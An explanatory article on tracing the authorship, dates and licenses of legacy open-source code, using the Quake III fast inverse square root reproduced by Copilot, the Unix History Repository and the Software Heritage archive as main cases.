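# Tracing the provenance and attribution of legacy open-source code in model training data

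## What provenance means for source code

The provenance of source code is the record of who wrote it, when they wrote it, what earlier versions it had and where people have copied it to. Attribution means naming the author and keeping the copyright notice and license text with the code, as most open-source licenses require. Both became more pressing when companies and researchers began to train language models on very large collections of public code, because the models sometimes reproduce that code without naming its source. Both are also hardest to establish for legacy code, meaning code whose early history predates the websites that now host most public software, because the record of its authors, dates or license is incomplete or was never made.

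A well-known case dates from 2 July 2021. Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created the web framework Flask, posted a recording of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that GitHub had recently announced. Ronacher typed the start of a function and Copilot supplied the rest: the fast inverse square root routine from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena, comments included, as Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code*, recounts. Copilot also supplied a license notice, and Ronacher's remark was about that: "that's not the right license Mr Copilot." The notice named a V. Petkov. According to DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, Petkov did not write the code, and the notice asked much less of users than the GNU General Public License (GPL), which id Software, the game's developer, had chosen. DeVault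 runs a company that competes with GitHub, but concedes that Ronacher provoked the output by typing "float Q_", the opening of the function's unusual name. The episode also has a near-contemporary record, which DeVault published two days later as sircmpwn (2021), in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*

It is much harder to say what the right notice would have been.

### The function and its copies

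The routine estimates 1/√x, which 3D graphics programs constantly need to scale vectors to length one. A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The routine reads those bits as if they were an ordinary integer, shifts them one place to the right, and subtracts the result from the constant 0x5f3759df. This roughly multiplies the exponent by −1/2, as taking an inverse square root does. The resulting bits, read as a floating-point number, give a first guess y₀, which one step of Newton's method improves to y₁ = y₀(3/2 − x·y₀²/2). For x = 16, y₀ is about 0.2416 and y₁ is about 0.2496; the true value is 0.25. In *Fast Inverse Square Root*, a mathematical note first written in February 2003, Lomont measured a maximum relative error of 0.175 percent and found the routine about four times as fast as the ordinary calculation.

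Lomont also found that other constants work. He derived one that gives a better first guess, and by numerical search found another that is slightly more accurate after the Newton step. Two programmers who worked out the trick separately would therefore have little reason to choose the same eight digits. The constant is good evidence that two pieces of code share an ancestor, though it doesn't help determine which came first.

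The game's source code became public on 19 August 2005, under the GPL. This is the easiest step in the function's history to verify, since anyone can open q_math.c and read the function. Copies sometimes cite this source. For example, the GitHub user kvpb posted the function with a link to the exact lines in id Software's GitHub repository. That repository is a later upload of the 2005 release, since GitHub opened only in 2008.

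Copies were circulating well before then. Lomont found the code on the gamedev.net forum, traced a discussion of it on Usenet (a network of public discussion groups) to 9 January 2002, and found it in the source of Crystal Space, a 3D engine hosted on SourceForge, and in two other libraries. In 2003 he thought that each library had taken it from Quake III, but id Software would not release that game's source for another two and a half years. Robertson (2012) noticed the same gap in *A Brief History of InvSqrt*, an undergraduate thesis, and suggested that pieces of the source had leaked. That is a guess, and the copies could equally have come from whatever source id Software itself had used. Popular retellings tend to omit this earlier history. Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3* describes experts puzzling over the constant as soon as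 the code was open source, but Lomont had already asked about it in 2003.

The copies also differ in their text, though the arithmetic is the same. Lomont printed a function named InvSqrt, with a variable called xhalf. The game's function is named Q_rsqrt and has a constant called threehalfs.

### Who devised it

The obvious candidate for the author of Quake III's fast inverse square root was John Carmack, id Software's best-known programmer. Ryszard Sommefeldt, a writer on graphics hardware, asked him in April 2004 and published his answer in Beyond3D's *Origin of Quake3's Fast InvSqrt()*: "Not me, and I don't think it is Michael." He meant Michael Abrash, who had worked with him on the first Quake. Carmack suggested Terje Mathisen, a specialist in assembly language. Mathisen replied that he had written a different fast inverse square root for a Swedish researcher's fluid chemistry simulations.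 His version used a lookup table and was far more precise. Sommefeldt then asked Gary Tarolli, a founder of the graphics-chip company 3dfx, who recognized the code at once. Tarolli remembered coming across it more than ten years earlier, rederiving it and trying different values for the constant, but he too declined credit for it.

geo (2006), a Slashdot user, passed the article on to that site's large readership in December 2006, and the publicity produced a claimant. Greg Walsh told Beyond3D that he had written the function at Ardent Computer, to speed up programs that could not use the vector hardware of the company's Titan graphics computer. The idea had grown out of his work there with Cleve Moler, the author of MATLAB. Kubota, the company that funded Ardent, also employed Tarolli as a consultant, which would explain how the code reached him and then 3dfx. From 3dfx, Beyond3D takes it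 to id Software through a programmer named Brian Hook.

Walsh is the best-supported candidate for the function's author, and his account fits Tarolli's recollection. But the claim rests on his own account, given some fifteen years after the event, and Beyond3D prints no code listing from Ardent to support it. The claim that the function passed from 3dfx to id Software is weaker still, because it is inferred from where people worked, without a statement from Hook. Six years later, Robertson still called the author unknown and wondered whether there was a single author, since several programmers might have developed the function as it passed between them. None of these inquiries established who at id Software typed in the commented version that Copilot reproduced.

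### Version control and licenses

Much of this detective work might have been unnecessary if the function had been written ten or fifteen years later. Version control software records each change to a set of files. In Git, which most projects now use, each recorded change is a commit, with an author, a date and a message. A project's files and commits together make up a repository. A website that hosts repositories is a forge, and GitHub is the largest. Git stores the exact content of each version of a file as a blob and identifies it by a hash, a short string computed from the file's bytes. Identical files always have the same hash. But an extra space or line break changes the hash, as Shape of Code's *Obtaining source code for training LLMs* points out, so hashes alone will not connect the game's file to a copy from which someone has removed the comments, as Robertson did for his thesis.

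A commit lists the person who recorded the change, who may not have written the code. If a student pastes the Quake function into a homework project, the commit shows the student's name and the date they pasted it.

Provenance also includes the license. Copyright arises without registration or notice, and *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (2018) states that a programmer who publishes code with no license keeps the exclusive copyright. Being able to read code on a forge therefore doesn't give anyone permission to reuse it. A permissive license, such as MIT, BSD or Apache, allows almost any reuse as long as the notices stay with the code. A copyleft license also requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to put it under the same license. The GPL applies this requirement to the whole of the larger program, while the Mozilla Public License, a weaker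 copyleft license, applies it only to the licensed files.

Much of the early argument about Copilot concerned only the GPL. Wheeler (2021), in *It's not just the GPL or protective licenses*, rightly objected that practically every open-source license requires attribution. If license terms apply to a model's output, a notice that credits the wrong person would also be a problem under the MIT license.

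### From public code to a training corpus

To build a training corpus, developers crawl forges for repositories or take them from an archive that has already done so. They then remove identical and nearly identical files and filter the rest by license, usually keeping files with a permissive license and often those with none. Di Cosmo, who directs the Software Heritage archive, reports in *Open Code LLMs and Software Heritage* that The Stack v2, a public corpus drawn from that archive, shrank from 67.5 terabytes to 32.1 and finally to 2.4, or 775 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Training then adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it predicts each token from those before it. The weights have no field for an author or a license. Provenance can also be lost before training, because deduplication does not guarantee that the surviving copy is the original or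 the one with its notice intact. The Stack v2 also includes only GitHub repositories, so code that began on a tape or an older forge could enter only if somebody had since uploaded it to GitHub.

### Four questions in one case

Ronacher's recording therefore raises four separate questions: which copy of the function was in the training corpus, who first wrote it, what license covers it, and whether Copilot's output derives from it. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish finding candidate sources in a known corpus from assigning authorship, judging plagiarism, and testing what a model has memorized. Their tool only finds candidate sources, and they state that a match does not prove memorization.

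Copilot probably learned the function from several copies, but which ones is unknown. Sargent (2021) reported in *GitHub Copilot sparks debates* that GitHub's support staff told one developer that the training had covered all public code on the site, adding "We don't distinguish by license type". In an internal trial with Python code, GitHub (2021) found that every snippet Copilot recited appeared in at least ten files. The function's name and comments place the output in the game's branch of the family, not the InvSqrt branch. The Petkov notice could have come from a file in which someone had pasted the function beneath their own header, or Copilot could have joined two unrelated pieces of training text. Only a search of the corpus could show which happened, and the corpus is not public.

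Finding the right file would not have established who wrote the code, because every copy in the corpus could credit id Software even if Greg Walsh wrote it.

id Software released the code under the GPL in 2005, but it could license only what it owned. If Walsh wrote the function as an employee of Ardent, US law would ordinarily give the copyright to Ardent, and Beyond3D's account mentions no permission from Ardent to anyone. The copies that Lomont found cannot have come with the 2005 license. In *sqrt.h*, a later file in a software library of the physics laboratory CERN, Piparo, Hauth and Innocente (2012) describe their implementations as "born on" the Quake function and put them under the GNU Lesser General Public License, a weaker copyleft license. Whether they needed anyone's permission depends on how much of the text they copied, because copyright protects a program's wording but not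 its method. The function may also be too short to protect. Ronacher told Sargent that it comes down to two lines without its comments, though he thought it hard to deny copyright to something so distinctive.

The evidence for derivation is about as strong as it can be for the 2021 output, because the comments do nothing in the calculation and no one would arrive at them independently. The evidence is less clear in Hanmongkolchai's 2025 rerun. StarCoder2, whose builders had kept only permissively licensed and unlicensed code, was asked in plain words for a fast inverse square root in C. It produced the InvSqrt variant, line for line as Lomont printed it apart from the function's name and the comments. The constant makes independent invention very unlikely, but the variant has circulated since at least 2003, in articles as well as in code, so there is no way to tell which copy the model saw.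 Comma, trained only on openly licensed material, produced nothing that worked. It is a smaller and weaker model, so the failure may reflect its ability more than the contents of its corpus.

### What legacy code lacks

The function has attracted an unusual amount of curiosity. Most legacy code has the same gaps in its history, but nobody like Sommefeldt has investigated them. Often only finished versions survive from its early years, with no commits. Authors appear as initials, login names or forum handles, and the e-mail addresses beside them stopped working long ago. There may be no license file, either because the author never chose a license or because the terms were in a covering message that nobody kept. The original host may be gone. Even in 2003, Lomont recalled that someone online had credited Tarolli but could no longer find where.

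The provenance information missing from legacy code depends largely on when the code first circulated. In the 1970s and 1980s programmers exchanged code on magnetic tape and in Usenet postings. A posting has a date and a sender, who may not be the author, and a tape may have neither. From the late 1980s FTP archives, which were public file servers, held packaged releases. These preserve one snapshot per version but not the changes in between. CVS, the version control system that many open-source projects used in the 1990s, recorded individual changes, but file by file and under the login name of whoever submitted them. SourceForge offered free CVS hosting from 1999, so a single company held many of these histories. Git followed in 2005 and GitHub in 2008, and projects that moved there did not always bring their old histories. A program from a 1994 FTP archive that was uploaded to GitHub in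 2012 begins there with one large commit, dated 2012 and in the uploader's name, unless someone has rebuilt its lost history.

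## Reconstructing the authorship of code older than version control

Volunteers have rebuilt a few lost histories by hand. The most thorough effort concerns Unix, the operating system that Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and their colleagues began at Bell Laboratories in 1969. The early Unix group used no version control. It numbered the editions of its printed manual, and it gave outsiders who asked for the software a copy of whatever was on the development machine at the time. To learn who wrote a line of early Unix, a researcher must therefore first find and date the files.

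### Finding and dating the files

*The Restoration of Early UNIX Artifacts* (Toomey, 2009) describes how members of the Unix Heritage Society, which has collected old versions of Unix since 1995, got several of them running again. The First Edition's kernel, the core of the system, survived only on paper. A team scanned the listing, corrected the machine-read text page by page, and ran the result in a simulator of the original computer. When the kernel went into an endless loop, they guessed that one instruction was missing from the listing and added it. They kept such changes in separate patch files, so readers can still distinguish the printed code from the 2008 repairs. Restorers sometimes have to add much more. According to the museum Living Computers, enthusiasts who revived an even older Unix had to write several missing programs from scratch, including the shell, which interprets the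 user's commands.

One tape held 512-byte blocks of source code without the directory that assigned blocks to files. Toomey recognized a few programs from their comments. Nearly two years later, he thought to use his own tool for comparing source code, which let him match fragments to files in later editions. Doug Merritt had been working separately on the same fragments, and the two checked their results against each other. Matching can identify a program this way, but it shows who wrote it only if someone already knows who wrote the later version.

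Dates were harder to establish because early Unix counted time in sixtieths of a second, which overflows a 32-bit counter after little more than two years. Between 1969 and 1973 the programmers therefore moved the starting point several times, usually back-dating existing files to match. To date a timestamp from those years, researchers must first work out which starting point applied. Toomey and his colleagues first dated one kernel to January 1973, then revised the date to August after comparing the kernel's contents with the known development of the system.

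### The Unix history repository

In *A Repository of Unix History and Evolution* (2017), Diomidis Spinellis describes combining much of the surviving material into a single Git repository. He started from 24 snapshots, each containing the files of one release from Bell Labs, the University of California at Berkeley, or the makers of 386BSD, a free Unix for personal computers. He then added two old version control repositories and the current one of FreeBSD, a free descendant of Berkeley's Unix. The 2017 version covers 1972 to 2016 and contains 496,000 commits from 973 contributors, 29 of them from Bell Labs and 691 from FreeBSD. Spinellis counted contributors by e-mail address, so someone with two addresses, such as Rodney Grimes of FreeBSD, counts twice.

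A snapshot has no commits, so Spinellis's software creates one synthetic commit for each file in a release to represent changes that nobody recorded at the time. It dates the commit by the file's modification time, takes the author from a list that Spinellis compiled, and generates a message identifying the file and the snapshot. For example, the kernel file nami.c has four such commits across the Bell Labs editions, all under Thompson's name, from August 1973, January 1975, July 1975 and May 1979. The last two are nearly four years apart, and only the final state of the file survives from that period.

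The lists of authors, which Spinellis calls maps, pair file path patterns with login names. For example, one rule attributes every file whose path begins with usr/src/cmd/diff to "doug", the login name of Doug McIlroy. The software tries the rules from top to bottom, and the last rule assigns a default author to any file the earlier ones didn't match. By 2017 the maps had 897 rules, and comments in the maps record where the information came from.

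The evidence behind the rules varies in strength. Manual pages in the first two editions had an "owner" section naming the person responsible for each command, which is about as reliable as a record from 1972 can be. For the Seventh Edition, Spinellis took the authors' names from the longer manual documents and credited those people with the programs described. That is usually reasonable, but it assumes that whoever documented a program also wrote it. He also used the location of files, since early kernels had one directory named ken and another named dmr, Ritchie's login name. He asked people when he couldn't determine authorship from papers or files.

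In *unix history git*, a message to the Heritage Society's mailing list, Spinellis (2014) described the gaps in his attribution data. He had nineteen Berkeley authors without login names and thirteen login names without known owners. Large pieces of code had no known author, including nearly 4,000 lines of chess and about half of the 16,488 lines in one directory of Berkeley's 1979 kernel. Reed (2014) answered some of the questions from old manual pages. He thought the login "cohen" belonged to Ellis Cohen, not Earl Cohen, who was also on the list. The 2017 tables give Ellis Cohen that login, while Earl Cohen and nine others of the nineteen have identifiers beginning with "x-", apparently placeholders. The chess program has since been attributed to Thompson.

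In 2017, a default rule still assigned the author for about 81 thousand synthetic commits. Spinellis puts this at 10 percent of the repository, but by his own totals it is 16 percent. The share among synthetic commits must be higher, because the total also includes the commits he imported from real version control systems.

### How finely it attributes a line

The Git command git blame lists, for each line of a file, the commit in which the line first appeared, with its author and date. It works backward through the history and can look for lines that someone moved or copied from another file. If each snapshot replaced the one before, git blame could not follow lines from one release to the next. Spinellis's software therefore moves the files of the previous release into a hidden directory before importing the next one. It then adds the new files one at a time while the old ones are still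 present, so git blame can match a line in a new file to its older copy and continue back from there. When the release is complete, the software deletes the hidden directory.

The method works well on the file pipe.c from Berkeley's release of October 1980. Git blame lists lines from 1974, 1975 and 1979 under Thompson's name, alongside a line from 1980 under the name of Bill Joy, who led much of the work at Berkeley. Spinellis writes only that Thompson and Joy "probably" wrote these lines.

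His caution is justified, because the three parts of the result differ in quality. The text is the most reliable, since a line either occurs in an earlier surviving snapshot or it doesn't. The date is less reliable. It records when the file was last saved before the release, and Spinellis considers it almost certain that some dates in the earliest editions reflect later handling of the files. The author's name is the least precise, because it applies to a whole file. If Ritchie corrected three lines in one of Thompson's files, git blame will attribute them to Thompson unless the map credits both men. Even then, Git's author field holds only one person. Alfred Aho, Peter Weinberger and Brian Kernighan wrote the programming language awk, but only Aho appears in that field. The other two are listed in extra lines of the commit message.

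Attribution is more detailed where people recorded their own changes. Volunteers who repaired 386BSD in 1992 and 1993 wrote a short file for each patch with its title, author and description, and Spinellis turned these files into 171 commits. More recent code does not always have a better record of authorship. For FreeBSD releases 5.4 to 7.0, git blame stops at an April 2005 conversion from CVS to its successor, Subversion.

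The oldest substantial code that Spinellis found in FreeBSD 10.2 is a short passage in timezone.c, five lines of which git blame attributes to Ritchie and dates to January 1979. In the 2026 conference talk *The V4 Tape in the Unix History Repo*, Spinellis called their presence a mystery, because Berkeley was supposed to have removed the code of AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, from its open-source releases. The puzzle is now mostly historical, because Caldera, which then held rights to Unix, put the early editions under a permissive license in 2002.

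### The Fourth Edition tape

In July 2025, staff at the University of Utah found a magnetic tape of Fourth Edition Unix in a storage room, which provided a test of the whole procedure on new material. Until then, only that edition's manual, dated November 1973, seemed to have survived. In SIGGRAPH's *UNIX V4 and the Utah Teapot* (2026), the doctoral student Thalia Archibald recounts how the Computer History Museum recorded the tape's analog signal, which software then decoded into about 2.4 megabytes of data. The tape's checksums, numbers that reveal reading errors, were correct. However, Spinellis mentioned in his talk that people who examined the contents found some blocks out of place and moved them by hand.

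In *An initial analysis of the discovered Unix V4 tape*, written that December, Spinellis reports that the tape contained a complete system, with source code, compiled programs and a compiled kernel. He removed the compiled files, since projects normally keep only source code under version control, and made synthetic commits from the rest. As before, he took the dates from the files and the authors from a map, which he based on what he knew of the editions before and after. Where he had no information, he entered "ken,dmr", for Thompson and Ritchie together.

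Spinellis (2025) then asked in *unix v4 tape found*, another message to the mailing list, who had written the tape's version of the SNOBOL language, its simulator for floating-point arithmetic, its sorting routine and its mathematical library. Answers came within about eight hours. McIlroy (2025), who had been there at the time, credited the sorting routine to Lee McMahon and the library to Robert Morris. He added that Morris's gamma function was "utter nonsense near the poles", which he had learned from Peter McIlroy, who later rewrote the library for Berkeley's Unix. Spinellis's final account also credits Morris with the simulator.

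Spinellis's 2014 appeal included a SNOBOL program of 1,606 lines among the unattributed code. Ritchie had described the program as a quick entertainment for Thompson in a 2004 message in the list's own archive, but a list member pointed Spinellis to it only eleven years after the appeal. Spinellis also received private confirmation that Thompson wrote it, from someone he did not name: "definitely ken -- noone else ever touched it".

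These are good witnesses, but they were recalling work from more than fifty years earlier, and their answers don't always agree with the older maps. The 2017 tables credit a routine named hypot to Ritchie and Thompson, but the hypot on the tape is part of the library that McIlroy attributes to Morris. There may have been two versions, or one attribution may be wrong. Neither man cites a document that would settle the question.

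The remaining "ken,dmr" attributions are guesses, though sensible ones, because Thompson and Ritchie wrote most of the system. Ritchie once advised readers to take an unexplained "we" in his own writing as Thompson "with some assistance from me". But the repository records files with unknown authors the same way as files the two wrote together, with Thompson as author and Ritchie as co-author.

It is uncertain whether the tape should count as the Fourth Edition. Archibald (2025) argued on the mailing list that its label and accompanying manual belong to the Fourth, but its contents are close to the Fifth, whose manual came out in June 1974, the month Bell Labs sent the tape. The evidence from the commands is mixed. Of those that first appear in the Fifth Edition's manual, *unix v4 tape found* lists seven that are on the tape and four that are missing. The dates conflict too. One member, glancing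 at the files, saw only timestamps from 10 to 12 June 1974, whereas Spinellis calculated an average of 6 March for the source files he imported. These dates can't both describe the same files, and the member may have been looking mainly at compiled programs, which Spinellis had removed.

The tape also changed the apparent origin of existing code in the repository. Spinellis ran git blame on the Fifth Edition again and found that 52,238 of its roughly 67,000 lines now traced back to the Fourth. Without the tape, most of those lines could have been traced only to the Fifth, whose files are on average about eight months younger. The repository therefore shows only when a line first appears in the surviving code, and the discovery of another tape could change that date again.

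### A procedure for other old software

In 2019 the Software Heritage archive and the University of Pisa, with support from UNESCO, turned this kind of work into a general procedure. *The Software Heritage Acquisition Process* (Bussi, Di Cosmo et al., 2019) divides it into four phases. In the first, collection, a team gathers whatever survives, such as printouts, tapes, manuals and letters, and stores it unchanged. The team also transcribes or scans any code that exists only on paper. In the second, curation, a curator separates the versions, establishes a main author and a release date for each, and builds a Git history from these findings. The curator must also find out who owns the material and, if necessary, get permission to publish it. In the third, archiving, the team submits the finished history to Software Heritage. The last phase, presentation, covers exhibitions and websites.

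The curator enters the findings in a table with one row per version, and a script turns each row into a commit. This is coarser than Spinellis's method, which makes a commit for every file, but it shows more clearly who did what. Git has separate fields for the author of a change and the committer, who recorded it. Spinellis puts the historical author in both. The tutorial from Software Heritage (2025) lists the historical author as the author and the curator as the committer, each with their own date. In its example, "Colmerauer et al." are the authors in May 1972 and Mathilde Fichen is the committer in May 2024, so a reader can see that someone assembled the history half a century later. However, Git requires an exact time and has no way to mark it as approximate, so the author date in the example is midnight on 1 May 1972.

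If another version of the code turns up after the source repository is finished, the guide's procedure is to delete the repository and rebuild it from the table. A Git commit's identifier depends on the history before it, so every commit after the inserted version gets a new identifier, and references to the old identifiers no longer work in the rebuilt history.

The guide lists separate roles for collecting, storing, curating and archiving, though one person may fill several of them. It doesn't estimate the hours, but other cases give some idea of the effort. Spinellis first asked the mailing list for help in 2013 and was still correcting author attributions in 2025. Software Heritage's page *Collect and Curate Legacy Code* refers to "significant human intervention" and urges teams to work while the original programmers are alive. *SWHAP Workshop, September 14th and 15th, 2023* (Fichen,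 Gruenpeter and colleagues, 2023) describes planning a fuller guidebook with 15 participants, including museum and library specialists, engineers and retired computer scientists.

All this makes sense for what the guide calls "landmark" software. But by September 2019 Software Heritage had automatically collected more than 6 billion distinct files from over 90 million places, and no one could research even a small fraction of them this way. Unix also had the unusual advantages of printed manuals with names in them, a society of enthusiasts and several authors who still answer e-mail. The author of a small utility from 1991 may be just as easy to find, or may be dead and forgotten, so we can't tell from the successes with Unix how often such a search would work.

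### What conversions lose

Many old projects did use version control, and conversion software moved their histories into Git. These histories record real changes from the time, but the names attached to those changes can still be wrong.

Subversion, like CVS, kept only the submitter's login name. In many projects only a few people could submit changes. Everyone else sent patches by e-mail, and a careful maintainer would name the sender in the commit message. A converter that uses only the login name lists the maintainer as both author and committer in Git, even though the commit message may name the person who wrote the patch.

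Each login name also has to be matched to a person, because Git expects a name and an e-mail address. *Beam Energy Dependence of Dielectron Production in Au+Au Collisions* (2017), a physics work that includes instructions for converting its experiment's CVS repository, explains that a proper conversion needs a list matching every login name to a full name and address. The project could get this information from the laboratory's database or from finger, a Unix command that looks up a user's details. Spinellis used the same command on a FreeBSD computer to identify 60 people. If a project's server no longer exists, there is nothing to query. Where CVS had recorded no author, the physics project's conversion inserts a made-up general user.

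The history of the programming language Perl shows several of these problems together. McAdams (2008), in *Perl 5 Development Now on Git*, reports that Sam Vilain spent more than a year assembling 21 years of changes. The project had used Perforce, a commercial version control system, since 1997. For the other changes, Vilain drew on published releases, mailing list archives and patches from former release managers' hard drives. In *Ripping the Perl Perforce repository*, mugwumpjism (2007), evidently Vilain, noted partway through the work that many changes named their real authors only in the message, and that he still had to copy those names into the author field. One series of maintenance releases existed in Perforce as just five changes.

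Perl 5's finished Git repository had 36,647 commits and 926 contributors, according to *Perl 5 Now on Git* (Jensen, 2008). Some commits have the placeholder address unknown@longtimeago, which makes the missing information obvious. In others, the author field oversimplifies who wrote the code. A test version from February 1996 is attributed to "Perl 5 Porters", the collective name of Perl 5's developers, but the final release that followed is attributed to Andy Dougherty alone. Six patches from early 1995 also list Dougherty as their author, including one described as "various fixes". He may have written all of them, but the record would look the same if he had been a release manager gathering other people's fixes.

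Jensen also noticed a garbled message in a commit by Larry Wall, Perl's creator, from 11 January 1995. The message has the path of a temporary SSH file where a Perl variable should be, but SSH, a secure login program, was first released later that year. The conversion software had apparently treated Perl's variables as its own and substituted their values.

Conversions can also damage a file's history and the times of its changes. *Fat tails, long memory, maturity and ageing in open-source software projects* (2008) points out that CVS could not record file renames, so a renamed file appears as a new one, and whoever renamed it looks like its first author. Researchers can list the old and new names by hand, but that is practical only for small projects. *20-MAD* (2020), a dataset of twenty years of work on Mozilla and Apache software, lacks time zones for all code that began in CVS or Subversion.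 Its makers also tried to merge the different names and addresses of the same person, but in the latest version they rechecked the results only for developers with more than a thousand commits. This left out occasional contributors, who are already the worst documented in old records.

The missing time zones can help locate where a project's imported history ends. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) treats the first commit with a time zone other than UTC, the international standard time, as the start of the project's native history. This test is useful for old Apache projects, but it will place the boundary too late if the first people to use Git were working in Britain in winter.

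The simplest way to lose authorship information is to upload old files that have no history to convert. According to Software Heritage's tutorial, Git then credits the uploader as both author and committer by default. Most people who upload an old program have never read the tutorial, and Git doesn't prompt them to enter another name.

### Synthetic history on GitHub

A careful reconstruction is harder to recognize than a bulk import from 2012, which looks suspicious because thousands of lines appear on one day. Spinellis marks each synthetic commit as such, but only in its message. The author, committer and date fields look the same as those of a change recorded at the time.

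Spinellis gave every commit an e-mail address that its author can link to a GitHub account, so GitHub shows commits from the 1970s with a link to Thompson's current account. Other people created memorial accounts for Thompson's late colleagues Ritchie and Joe Ossanna. This is a generous way to give credit, but someone who hasn't read Spinellis's paper could easily mistake the page for Thompson's own record.

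The number of commits also depends partly on how the history was reconstructed. Spinellis's earlier paper, *A repository with 44 years of Unix evolution*, gives 659 thousand commits up to 2015, while the 2017 paper gives 496 thousand up to 2016. The later version leaves out some of FreeBSD's branches, which may explain the drop. Measuring a programmer's contribution by counting commits would therefore give different results in the two versions, even though the programmer's work is the same.

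The oldest entries in the Unix History Repository give guessed dates to the second. One has Ken Thompson working on the file u5.s at 05:00:00 on 20 June 1972. The file is part of the First Edition kernel, which survived only as a printout, so it had no modification time to copy. Spinellis's own average dates make the First Edition three weeks younger than the Second, a mismatch he says he still needs to examine. A program that collects authors and dates from Git without reading the commit messages would record that Thompson made a change at that exact time.

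## How archives identify files and date their first appearance

For most legacy code, the practical alternative to research like Spinellis's is to search a very large collection of public code for the earliest copy. Researchers can use two such collections: Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in partnership with UNESCO, and World of Code, a project centered at the University of Tennessee. Companies that check software for license problems keep their own collections, but *World of Code* (Ma, Dey and colleagues, 2020) points out that outsiders can't tell how complete those are.

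### What the archives contain

Software Heritage collects code without judging it first, because the value of a piece of code may become apparent only later (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023, *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem*). The archive therefore also contains plenty of code that doesn't build. For each forge or package repository, one program lists the projects and another copies each project and converts its history to a common format. Crawling began with GitHub in July 2015, and since 2019 anyone has been able to ask the archive to collect a particular repository.

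The Software Heritage archive held over 27 billion distinct files from more than 421 million projects in December 2025, according to its *Activity Report 2025*. The director's letter in the same report gives 56 billion files, a figure that probably includes directories and commits. Zacchiroli (2026), the archive's chief scientific officer, also gave 27 billion in a February talk and said the files take up about two petabytes compressed. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive covered more than 443 million repositories by October 2026.

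World of Code collects only Git repositories. Its builders find them through the search interfaces of forges and through package registries, retrieve the contents, and arrange them in tables that link files, commits, authors and projects. They built it to provide these links. According to Ma and colleagues, Software Heritage offered no way in 2020 to list all the projects that contain a given commit. *Bridge* (2026) reports 4.7 billion commits and 19.6 billion distinct files in the May 2024 version of World of Code. *Deforking the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) reports 5.87 billion commits from 268.9 million repositories in version V2604.

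Many of those repositories are forks, copies of a whole project that developers make in order to change it. Two people practically never produce the same Git commit independently, so Mockus grouped repositories that share commits into about 205 million separate projects. He also compared the collection with GitHub's public record of 135 million forks. World of Code lacked 65 percent of the forks, most of them empty or never used. It also lacked the repository that the fork came from in 11 percent of cases, a more serious gap for anyone looking for an original.

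### Code rescued from closed forges

Some code is still public only because Software Heritage copied it before the forge hosting it shut down. Software Heritage (2020) counted over 1.5 million repositories from Google Code and more than 100,000 from Gitorious. According to Software Heritage's *Archive ChangeLog*, the Gitorious import finished in April 2016, and the three Google Code imports, one for each version control system, finished between June 2017 and March 2018.

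Bitbucket stayed open but dropped support for Mercurial, a rival to Git, and announced that it would delete all Mercurial repositories on 1 June 2020. Octobus, a company that specializes in Mercurial, downloaded the public ones. Software Heritage's *250.000 endangered Mercurial repositories rescued!* (2020) reports 250,000 repositories, and Octobus' *Announcing the Mercurial public Bitbucket archive* (2020) puts the data at about 6 terabytes. Converting all the data for the main archive took until October 2021.

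SourceForge is still running, and it matters more for legacy code because many projects moved there around 2000. In *Archiving SourceForge*, Software Heritage reported 182,000 Git repositories and about 102,000 Subversion repositories, and said the CVS repositories were still to come. The changelog runs to April 2023 and lists no completed CVS import, although the CVS repositories hold the site's oldest recorded histories.

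### Computing a content identifier

Both archives identify a file by the hash that Git computes from its content. Take a file that contains the words "hello world" and a line break, twelve bytes in all. Git puts a short header in front, consisting of the word "blob", a space, the number 12 and a zero byte. It then applies the hash function SHA-1 to the header and the content together, which gives 40 hexadecimal digits:

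`3b18e512dba79e4c8300dd08aeb37f8e728b8dad`

Software Heritage adds a prefix to make a Software Hash Identifier, or SWHID:

`swh:1:cnt:3b18e512dba79e4c8300dd08aeb37f8e728b8dad`

The prefix contains the name of the scheme, its version number and the type of object, here the content of a file. Anyone can compute a SWHID from the file alone. The scheme became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, on 23 April 2025.

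Deleting the line break leaves eleven bytes, and Git's hash becomes:

`95d09f2b10159347eece71399a7e2e907ea3df4f`

A reader can't tell from the two hashes that the files differ by one invisible character. A file's hash also contains no filename, date or author. A user can append the address where the archive found the file, the file's path and a range of lines, but these only locate a copy.

Cryptographers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Software Heritage stores several checksums for each file. A much more common problem with old code is that one program has many hashes.

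### Why copies of old files stop matching

A text file that moves from Unix to DOS usually gains a carriage return at the end of every line, and old file transfer programs could make that change automatically. A later maintainer may convert the file to UTF-8, the modern text encoding, which changes the bytes of any accented letter, often in an author's name. Editors also remove trailing spaces and replace tabs. Each of these changes gives the file a new hash, even though the program still does the same thing.

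Version control itself can cause the mismatch. CVS and its predecessor RCS let programmers put the keyword `$Id$` in a file, and replaced it with the filename, revision number, date and login name each time someone retrieved the file. Suppose that a file contains this line in its author's repository:

`$Id: sort.c,v 1.7 1994/03/02 10:15:00 jones Exp $`

After another project imports the file into its own CVS repository, the line may read:

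`$Id: sort.c,v 1.1 1998/11/20 08:02:11 smith Exp $`

The code is unchanged, but the hashes differ, and the second line has replaced what may have been the file's only mention of Jones. Where the original line survives, it is good evidence of a file's age, but a hash lookup does not use it.

One remedy is to remove such differences before comparing. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2020) tried this on individual lines in *Software Provenance Tracking at the Scale of Public Source Code*. They removed spaces, tabs and trailing semicolons from about 2.5 million C files in commits dated 1980 to 2001, then compared the roughly 64 million resulting lines. With this method, the two versions of sort.c would differ in a single line. The researchers concluded that tracking lines across the whole archive looked feasible, but did not build a system to do it.

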